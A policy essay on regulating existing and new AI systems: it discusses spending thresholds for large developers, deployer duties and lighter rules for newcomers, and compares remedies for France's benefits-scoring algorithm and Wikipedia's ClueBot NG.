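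A company might try to avoid the rules by splitting its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies could reach the threshold that the split would be obvious. They are less confident about exempting small developers. The exemption spares start-ups, but if dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, the law will not cover many of the people who can misuse them. They admit that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate that wider group.

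The proposal also leaves out narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims. It would not cover most of the hiring and medical tools that the AI Act exempts, because their makers rarely spend close to $1 billion on research.

Released weights also limit what rules for developers can achieve. The law could make a large developer test a model before publishing it, but the developer could not recall the copies afterwards. Deployers can also create risks. If a hospital lets a language model order medicines, the model's developer may not know, so the hospital needs duties based on its own use of the system.

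The sample wording covers developers based on their spending over two calendar years, so a developer that stopped its research would soon fall outside the law even if customers were still using its old models. Legislators could close this gap by keeping the duties in force for as long as the company supplies those models. Supervising whole companies still does not guarantee safety. American regulators were supervising Washington Mutual when it failed in 2008, in the largest bank failure in the country's history.

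### Lighter rules for newcomers

Besides requiring more of old systems, legislators can narrow the gap by requiring less of new ones, as the device reform does in part. According to Calea Europeană, the committee supports regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out new devices under supervision. It also wants to halve assessment fees for small companies' orphan and children's devices, with safeguards to stop anyone passing off an ordinary device as one for children. Providers of medical AI would no longer have to meet overlapping requirements in the AI Act and the device regulation.

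In the keep-or-replace example, complying with the rule cost $0.3 million a year, so the owner kept a system that did $0.6 million of harm. If a lighter rule cost only $0.1 million and reduced the replacement's harm to $0.2 million, slightly more than under the strict rule, she would replace the old system. The total of costs and harm would then fall from $1.6 million to $1.1 million.

The example works because the old system is much worse than the new one. If the old system were nearly as good, a lighter rule would give up protection and gain little. Cutting duplicate paperwork is safer than cutting tests, because tests give buyers a reason to trust the newcomer. Lighter rules also don't help when an owner doesn't want to replace her system at any price.

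### A benefits score and a Wikipedia bot

In 2023 the campaign group La Quadrature du Net published the code of older versions of the system that France's family benefits agency uses to score claimants. In those versions, unemployment or a low income raised a household's score. If the system is high-risk under the AI Act, the agency has until August 2030 to comply. The agency might argue that it is not high-risk because the score only selects cases for staff to examine and does not decide anyone's benefits.

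Since 2010, volunteers have run ClueBot NG on the English-language Wikipedia, where it uses machine learning to recognise vandalism and undo it, often within seconds. Its operators say they have set it to undo no more than about one good edit in a thousand, and that at this setting it catches around 40 percent of vandalism. The AI Act does not list this use as high-risk, but suppose legislators extended the high-risk duties to all software that removes what people write in public, and gave existing systems the same deadline as the benefits score.

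| Remedy | Benefits score | Wikipedia bot |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset date | Suitable, since the agency has staff and a budget | Volunteers might switch the bot off |
| Retrofit order | Could make the agency remove an unfair factor | Rarely worth a regulator's time |
| Periodic renewal | A full review every few years and after major retraining | A short repeat of the original tests |
| Register with a baseline | The factors, the error rates for different groups and the actions that follow a score | A public page with the bot's error rate and powers |
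| Limit on cumulative change | A cap on wrongly selected households in each group | A cap on good edits undone |
| Trigger based on capability or use | Applies because of the use, whatever the system's age | Applies if the bot gains new powers |
| Duties on large developers | No effect | No effect, unless the bot starts using a large developer's model |
| Lighter rules for newcomers | Could make a better score cheaper to introduce | Would help someone who wanted to write a better bot |

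The deadline suits the benefits score because a high score can lead to an intrusive investigation. The fear of shortages that arises with medical devices doesn't apply here, because an agency that missed the deadline could temporarily select claims for investigation at random and keep paying everyone.

The same deadline could force the bot to shut down. The volunteers who run it have no compliance department and no customers to charge for a conformity assessment. Without the bot, readers would see more vandalism, and other volunteers would spend more time undoing it by hand. The bot's mistakes are also easy to fix, because Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of a page and anyone can restore a good edit.

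A lighter duty would still catch a worrying change. Suppose the operators replaced the classifier with a language model that rewrote medical articles and blocked the accounts of anyone who objected. The system's name would stay the same, but the operators would have to list the new model and its two new powers in the register, and a regulator could then ask for a proper assessment. English Wikipedia already has a similar rule, under which anyone who wants a bot to take on a new task normally has to ask a group of experienced volunteers, who often require a trial first. A law could accept that procedure as long as the results stayed public.

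For the benefits score, registration would be useful but not enough. Suppose the agency began to suspend payments automatically above a certain score. The model's file and hash would stay the same, and only the list of permitted actions would show the change. A claimant whose rent was due would need a regulator with the power to stop the suspensions immediately, even if the rest of the system had years left to comply.
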